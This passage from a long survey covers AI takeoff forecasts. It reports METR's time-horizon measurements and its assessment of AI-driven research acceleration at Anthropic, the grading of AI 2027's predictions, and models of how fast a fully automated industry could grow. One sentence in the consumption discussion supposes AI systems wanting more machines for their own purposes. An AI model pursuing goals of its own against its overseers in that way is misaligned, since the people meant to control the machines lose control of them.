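The initial speed-up largely determines how fast progress would be in the first few months, whether r is above or below 1. The distance to the limits of software matters mainly for the extreme forecasts, because an explosion that yields three years of progress would end well before reaching most of the proposed limits.

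Even so, the two sides give similar odds. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion that raises effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed chips. Epoch AI's more sceptical analysis gives about 15% for five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. The gap is wider in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil, long a critic of the idea, gives around a 20% chance of an explosion that leads to AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Much of that gap is about timing, because Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and a feedback loop that hasn't closed by 2029 can't cause an explosion by then, however strong it would be.

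Experiments could narrow the range. Epoch AI suggests repeating the comparisons between old and new designs at much larger scales, and measuring how progress changes when researchers have less computing power. Outsiders mostly can't afford these experiments, but the leading AI companies probably know parts of the answer already. METR's note refers to a list of the data METR would like those companies to publish.

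## What has been measured about the pace of AI progress

Most of the direct evidence about how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own. Since 2025 METR has published a running measure of the tasks models can finish, and in 2026 it spent eleven weeks examining research inside Anthropic. Both sets of results suggest progress has sped up, but they mainly cover work that a computer can check.

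### Time horizons

METR pays software engineers, machine learning specialists and security experts to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model attempts each task six times, and METR then fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time people needed. The time horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

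GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and seventeen minutes, but its results on tasks around that length were very uneven. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR published its first results in March 2025, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, with a margin of error from 107 to 161, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Counting only from 2024, the doubling time is 89 days. Part of this apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks. The new set lowered one GPT-4 version's measured horizon by 57% and raised GPT-5's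 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper even though neither model had changed.

By then the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR had 31 tasks that it thought would take a person at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. It put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

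METR added harder tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold if it doubles every seven months. The exact rate depends on what one counts, since growth from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies a doubling every 4.2 months. In January Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March thought this much too low. The November figure is close to the January guess, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

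The update also included tasks that are hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. But deciding which research direction to pursue is probably more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug, so the 27-hour figure is a poor guide to how soon AI could run a research programme.

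METR rejects the idea that its chart shows AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, though people often post it online to suggest this, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and the human completion times it uses are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, so a model might have a time horizon of a day in programming and much less elsewhere.

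### Eight times as much code

Time horizons measure what a model can do, but a takeoff depends on how much faster AI makes research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to estimate how this increase affects a researcher's total output.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, now produce eight times as much of it, and get no help from AI with their other work. Under a standard economic formula, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. If substitution is hard, AI must have made coding enormously faster for researchers to produce that much code, which frees a lot of their time for other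 work. If substitution is easy, researchers have moved most of their time into coding.

The eightfold figure is the weaker part of the calculation. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI. People also use AI to write code that they would not have written by hand, such as elaborate charts of a project's to-do list. Kwa allows for this and settles on about 2.5.

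Research needs chips as well as labour, so making researchers 2.5 times as productive does not make progress 2.5 times as fast. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55. Under that rule, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take about a 3.5-fold gain.

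### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's list of the data, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

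The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

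Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The result also depends heavily on the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace.

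METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, and thinks other factors probably had more influence when the acceleration began in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but that they see "signs of life".

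Outsiders cannot check the reasons for the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

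Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. None of this gives a strong reason to think the estimate is too high or too low. Anthropic might have wanted to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public, but a doubling would also cross one of its safety thresholds.

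In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

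### Why twice as fast is not yet an explosion

A software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, but METR mainly compares the average speed before October 2025 with the average speed after it. A lasting doubling of speed would be equally consistent with the early stages of an explosion and with a large one-off gain from good coding tools. Computing power was also growing, by about threefold a year on Kwa's estimate, and people still did much of the research.

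Even so, a doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a larger speedup in the research itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) infers this speedup from METR's figure. If software and training compute each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

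If labour and chips for experiments matter equally to software progress, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up, so going two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, as if they had ten days to work for every day that passes.

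Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, but self-reports are weak evidence for Cotra's guess. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Cotra's figure is also about three times what Greenblatt's rule requires for the same doubling, mainly because Cotra treats training compute separately and allows for ideas getting harder to find. The conversion from benchmark scores to researchers' productivity is very imprecise.

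A tenfold gain in labour that only doubles the pace of progress could support either side of the argument. Cotra expects the gain to compound and notes that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A sceptic could answer that so small a speedup means shortages of chips and ideas are already cancelling most of the benefit of the extra labour.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who co-wrote the estimate of the returns to research described earlier, now expects AI to fully automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before, because it is better at research, and improving faster, than he had realised. His estimate of the chance that full automation would then set off an explosion has risen only moderately. Better models have increased research labour by more than he expected, which makes an explosion more likely, but it is still uncertain whether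 more labour will lead to more effective research, because a shortage of chips for experiments could start to matter later.

The new evidence counts against the most pessimistic estimates of that shortage. Some published figures imply that, with a fixed stock of chips, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software progress. That is hard to believe if the pace has already roughly tripled, although some of the increase may have come from newly bought chips. A limit of six times the old pace would fit everything METR observed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this is one of the places where Anthropic removed the details.

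Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their models heavily in those fields, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration in the fourth measure, a test called WeirdML V2 in which models work without external tools, but it had too little early data to be sure. Some of the faster growth in scores may therefore come from training on the sort of problem that the benchmarks contain. That would still be real progress, and useful for writing software, but it would overstate how much faster AI is gaining the judgement that researchers need.

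### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027* contains dated predictions, so its forecasts are unusually easy to check. The first serious challenge was to the model behind those dates, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a blogger who writes as titotal. *AI 2027* had extrapolated METR's time horizons and given much of the weight to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

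Like the growth equation with r above 1, such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, that date is 45 months away whether AI's starting time horizon is one hour or one second, so the model depends very little on how capable AI is today. METR had compared several curves against data from 2019 to early 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted far better than a curve that reaches infinity. titotal also pointed out that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not match their model.

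Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, accepted several of the criticisms and revised it, but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI able to match people at tasks of any length would have an unlimited time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. This is a fair reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually, but it does not show when. Since then the measured doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four. That is the direction Lifland predicted, though changes in METR's tasks account for some of the fall.

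Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July raised this to about 75% after more data came in. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but did ordinary errands badly.

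| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | two versions of the forecast | 1.04 times or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

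Time horizons have two entries because the graph that titotal criticised contained an error, as Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge. Progress matched the curve they say they should have drawn, but was a third slower than the one they published. The overall percentage also depends on the choice of method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, not 65%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo think this is a worse indicator.

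At 65% of the original pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds within days of METR's report on Anthropic. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

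They calculate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February they had graded this same speed-up as behind schedule. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, from less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was below 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

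Lifland and his co-authors tried several methods, from a straight extrapolation of recent progress to their full model restricted to runs that match METR's estimate. The resulting dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's data about its own automation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If METR is wrong about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, several of them will be wrong together. Lifland and his co-authors could not settle on an explanation for their model's large error in August. That error means the model is not a strong basis for a precise date in 2027, but it came from underestimating the acceleration.

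### Test scores and effects in the world

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even accurate measurements of ability might be little help in predicting what AI will change and when, because a new ability has to pass through several slow stages before it transforms anything. Someone has to build a product around it, and organisations have to change how they work. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, this can take decades.

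One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that the health-records company Epic sold to American hospitals. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it on real patients, it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. Another is that factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, because the main benefit came only after owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests in November and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

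Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions that high test scores will soon lead to mass unemployment or very rapid economic growth. Revenue is the best evidence against the slow-adoption argument, since customers pay for what they find useful, and it is one of the few measures that have exceeded the forecasts in *AI 2027*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

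Each company's revenue grew at a fairly steady rate, three- to fourfold a year for OpenAI and about tenfold for Anthropic. Growth in the total accelerated because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Fast-growing revenue shows that AI is being adopted faster than electric motors were. It doesn't show that AI can do whole jobs, because a company can pay a great deal for a tool that only helps its programmers.

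Kokotajlo and his co-authors can also answer that their scenario doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt AI quickly, because the people who build the models are also their heaviest users. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies have stronger models than the public does and run them with roughly 10,000 times more computing power. These companies can adopt a new training method without approval from outside institutions such as hospitals or factories, and Anthropic's code output rose from 2.5 times its old level to eight times within about half a year. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe would matter much more once the AI had to act outside the company, for instance by running laboratories or building factories.

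In a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, members of both camps agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that such AI would not be normal at all if it arrived soon. They still disagree about how near it is.

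## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

An AI system can copy itself in minutes, but the factories, mines and power stations it would need multiply far more slowly, mainly because of labour. A company that doubles its machines needs people to run them, and a country can't build more workers as it can build more machines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that because of this limit, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment.

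If robots could do all the work, factories could make their own workforce. They could build more factories and more robots to run them, and growth would compound even without new inventions. The growth rate would depend on how much a given stock of machines produces in a year and how much of that output the machines use up.

### The von Neumann growth rate

Suppose an economy makes a single product, which serves as both its raw material and its machinery. Producing each dollar of yearly output takes $0.70 worth of machines. It also uses up $0.50 of the product as inputs and $0.05 to replace worn-out machines. If nobody consumes anything, $0.45 of each dollar is left for new machines, so the economy grows at 0.45/0.70 = 0.64 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 13 months here.

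A real economy has hundreds of industries that supply each other. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The most recent detailed American tables cover 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

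The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth such an economy can sustain. The condition is that everything the economy makes goes back into production:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry, and A, D and K are tables with a row and a column for each industry. Ax is what the industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces what wears out, and gKx is the new equipment needed for all of them to grow at rate g. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g that balances the equation with no industry producing a negative amount. With only one industry, the equation becomes 1 = 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.70g, as in the example above.

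In an economy with two industries, the growth rate depends on the balance between them. Suppose making a dollar of materials a year uses up $0.20 of materials and requires $2 of machines, making a dollar of machines a year uses up $0.40 of materials and requires $1 of machines, and nothing wears out. The supply of materials then matches their use only if the economy makes half as much material as machinery, by value. If both industries grow at a rate g, new machines must equal g times the machines in use. For each dollar of new machines, 1 = g × (0.5 × 2 + 1), which gives a continuous growth rate of 0.5 a year and a doubling time of 17 months. If poorer ores doubled the machinery needed for materials, doubling would take 25 months. An economy that started with too little machine-making capacity could not grow at its maximum rate until it had built more.

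### Binder's calculation

Binder applied this method to 398 American industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He began with free labour and then added the costs and delays one at a time. The results depend on how intensively the machines are used, so he gives them for three levels of use: today's level, wartime-style operation around the clock with normal maintenance, and a theoretical maximum in which nothing ever stops. He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two.

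| What the calculation includes | Machines used as now | Around the clock, with maintenance | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 a year (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| + cost of robots and chips | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| + costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| + construction delays | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
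| + substantial consumption | 0.23 (3 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

A robot economy that reinvested everything would double in 9 to 14 months, compared with about twenty years for the world economy today. The growth would come from heavy industry, with machinery rising from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to almost 20%.

Replacing workers costs surprisingly little in this calculation. A humanoid robot that cost $30,000 and worked nearly non-stop in place of labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. For mental work, Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that one server could replace more than a hundred workers. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. In Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the around-the-clock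 growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, so that doubling takes 18 months instead of 11. Growth is still very fast, but the difference is significant, contrary to his statement in his August article that even such an increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly".

Mining gets harder as an economy grows because companies use up the best deposits first. Copper is the bulk metal most affected. The average ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take hundreds of times as much energy. An economy ten times today's size would approach that limit, though aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Iron, which matters much more to a growing industry, is plentiful. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is scarcer, and he calculates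 that building four times today's capital stock would use up most of what remains.

Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because a machine waiting for its factory could have been making other machines. If T is the average delay in years and r the growth rate without any delay, the rate with the delay is

g = r × e^(−gT)

In the one-product example, a six-month delay reduces the growth rate from 0.64 to 0.50 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 13 months to 17. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because materials arrive throughout a project, an average delay of six months means construction takes about a year. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

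In the last row of the table, a bit more than half of the surplus goes back into growth, and people consume the rest. Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. If two countries start out equal, with a maximum growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as much as the second within two years. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in such an economy. Military competition is one possible answer, since there is no obvious point at which a rival has enough weapons. Without a motive like this, the people who control the machines might well choose slower growth, but AI systems that wanted more machines for their own purposes would not need customers.

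The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder also checked other rich countries, using coarser tables and assuming free labour. Among the reliable results, Germany's growth rate was the slowest at 0.39 a year, a doubling time of 1.8 years, and France's was the fastest at 0.68. He found no reliable data for China but expects its rate to be somewhat higher than the American one, because its industry uses more labour and less machinery.

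A narrow bottleneck could fail to show up even in tables with 398 industries, because each industry averages many products. Readers raised advanced chips as a possible bottleneck, since making them requires extremely complex equipment with long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. He admitted that he had not studied the problem in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

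The calculation assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do every job involved in making more machines, from repairing a blast furnace to wiring a substation. It doesn't show that this will happen. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writes that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Binder gives reasons to think that AI able to do all remote work could also do physical work. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a simple two-pronged hook, so crude hands can do skilled work if the mind controlling them is good enough. This is good evidence that robot bodies are not the main obstacle, but weaker evidence that machines could run a whole industry, because operators of remote-controlled arms have mostly done particular jobs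 in places prepared for them.

### Running on electricity

Binder's summary allows for a doubling of the equipment needed for mining and fuel. He says this covers both poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels to a more expensive electricity system. His separate calculations for electrification are less favourable. They use the 0.79 rate, with machines running around the clock and no construction delays, as their starting point:

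| Energy source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

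Electrification slows growth because solar farms, batteries and reactors require more equipment up front than a gas plant, and equipment is the scarce resource in a fast-growing economy. The summary's allowance lowers growth only to 0.70, well above the rates for nuclear or solar with batteries. Wind reaches 0.65 with projected 2030 costs, but that figure leaves out the storage or backup needed for calm weather. If Binder's own construction delays are added to the 2030 figures for nuclear and for solar with batteries, the doubling time is about 19 to 21 months if everything is reinvested, and roughly three years with substantial consumption.

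Solar might do even worse. A reader objected that four hours of batteries is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. A mixture of sources would probably do better than solar alone, and an economy that ignored the climate could keep burning abundant coal. So the range of 9 to 14 months applies to an economy that keeps most of its fossil fuels or gets clean power more cheaply than these projections suggest.

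### Changing how things are made

All these figures are based on the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers what a robot economy would do differently using only present or past methods. Such an economy could do without offices, canteens and drivers' cabs, and could build machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold in thirty years, so a machine built to last that long would be a negligible part of the economy for nearly all of its useful life.

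The von Neumann growth rate of the American economy, calculated from historical tables, has more than halved since 1947 because companies saved labour by installing more machinery. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment for each ton of steel. If robot labour were nearly free, some older methods like this might be the better choice.

Binder's central estimate after these changes is a doubling time of four to eight months. He calls this part of the work a "grab bag" of effects, each with its own uncertainties. The most certain effect comes from removing the things only human workers need, which would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 under his faster assumptions about construction. The rest depend on guesses, such as how flimsy a factory can be and whether 1947 methods would work with modern parts. He also assumes that permits and regulation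 take no time. He estimates that existing methods cannot achieve much more than about two doublings in eight months, so faster growth would need new technology.

### Three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical growth to begin after the software explosion and go more slowly, because companies can run millions of copies of a new AI model at once but would need years to build millions of robots. They make this argument in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

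Davidson and Hadshar start with people directed by AI, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would wear cameras and microphones and get instant advice from AI systems that also planned the work of whole factories. The estimate combines a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving into manual jobs.

That looks too high. Binder cites American data in which a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average one. He estimates that better management and similar changes could close only about a third of such gaps. Production also needs machines and materials, and running today's equipment nonstop would only roughly double its output. Even with excellent direction from AI, people would have to build many more machines before they could produce ten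 times as much.

In the next stage, robots replace the people. The factories together would have to be able to make every machine they contain, but no single robot would need to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate an initial doubling time of about a year in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value worth about half its physical capital. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management could shorten. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories raises that estimate to a year or two, and cheaper AI planning lowers it to about one. Elsewhere in the note they say "a few years", so they aren't confident about the exact figure. Their agreement with Binder isn't independent confirmation, because they credit him and a colleague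 with suggesting the comparison of output with capital.

The last stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that could build a wide range of structures. Whether anyone could make them is a separate question, but small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Bacteria can double in hours, while a factory has to move tons of material and wait for it to cool or harden.

### Could doublings take weeks or days?

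Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, because producers get better at making something the more of it they make. If the cost of building robots and factories halves, the same output pays for twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Across various industries, costs have halved after about one to ten doublings of production, and Davidson and Hadshar think one to five is likely for robots. The figure for the whole economy is three, but it counts doublings of research spending rather than production, so it applies only if research grows along with the robots.

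Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the three after that take nine months. After eighteen doublings and almost six years, a doubling takes less than a week. By then industry is about 260,000 times its original size, so doubling times can only get this short if industry can grow that much.

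Forethought thinks there is room for the number of humanoid robots to grow about a billionfold. It counts fewer than 100,000 so far and calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power a hundred trillion. If costs halve with every three doublings, that growth would cut the doubling time to a few hours. But robots are unusual in starting from almost nothing. The world already has a vast number of power stations, mines and steel mills, and Davidson and Hadshar allow for world energy use to grow only a thousand- to ten-thousandfold, which is ten to thirteen doublings. If costs fell at the same rate across industry as a whole, its doubling time would shorten from a year to between two and five weeks. If costs halve only after every five doublings, it would shorten to two to three months. They acknowledge that a kind of equipment whose costs fall less with each doubling could hold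 back everything else.

Construction delays are a bigger obstacle than limited learning. In the formula given earlier, doubling every week with an average delay of one week requires machines that produce 72 times their own value in a year, about 110 times as much as in the one-product example. With an average delay of a month, the machines must be more than a thousand times as productive as in that example. Binder lists processes that no amount of intelligence can eliminate, such as the hardening of concrete and the slow start-up of a new chip factory. Weekly doublings are therefore very hard to believe for an industry made of steel and concrete, and would require something much more like biology.

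Davidson and Hadshar use biology as their evidence. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so physics permits machines with brains to reproduce that quickly. The comparison is of limited help because flies and rats eat ready-made food, while a self-sufficient industry has to start with ore and sunlight. Duckweed is a better example because it can double within a few days on little more than light, air and mineral-rich water, but it only makes more duckweed. To support an industry, fast-growing machines would also have to produce chips, metals and power plants, or turn into things that could. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that AI might send such machines instructions to do this, but they don't describe a design.

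The claim that doublings might take days is therefore about what is physically possible. Doubling in a few months seems possible with existing methods if all the work is automated, while doubling in a few weeks would require both a lot of learning and much shorter delays. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss weekly doublings as a serious possibility, along with the limits set by natural resources.

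### Why economists expect less

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. The most developed argument for slow acceleration is *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). They treat production as a chain of tasks that all have to get done. Doing one task infinitely well doesn't help much, because the remaining "weak links" limit total output. They assume a low elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3. On that assumption, if AI did half of all human work, which accounts for a third of the economy, at infinite speed and no cost, total output would rise by less than a fifth.

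They also simulated the next few decades, and found that American growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Both simulations depend on estimates of how many tasks machines have taken over since 1950, which the two economists got by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". These estimates imply that machines' productivity grows at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. When the economists halve the estimated pace of automation, that gap falls to at least 0.1 points.

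Binder replies that workers who lose their jobs to machines can move to the tasks that remain. If people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold increase when machines take over 95% of tasks, but that figure assumes the amount of human work on the remaining 5% stays fixed. If all the displaced workers moved to those tasks and did them equally well, the same formula would allow more than a twentyfold increase.

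So Binder's arithmetic is correct, and twentyfold growth would take only four or five years at one doubling a year. His reply is weaker on whether people can move into the remaining tasks. If those tasks include repairing chip-making equipment, a former accountant may need years of training to do them, and the shortage of workers would appear long before production had grown twentyfold. Binder adds that people will probably have learned to automate the last tasks by then, but this predicts new technology, which his argument is supposed not to need.

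His answer on the rising cost of services is much stronger. As machines make goods cheaper, work that still takes human time becomes relatively expensive and accounts for more of what people spend, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may be hard to automate include running a kindergarten class, caring for a patient with dementia and playing professional sport, none of which a steel mill needs. Official GDP could therefore grow slowly because people were spending most of their income on nurses and teachers, even while the number of machines doubled every year. Their list also includes rewiring a renovated building, which is closer to the sort of work that could slow an industrial explosion.

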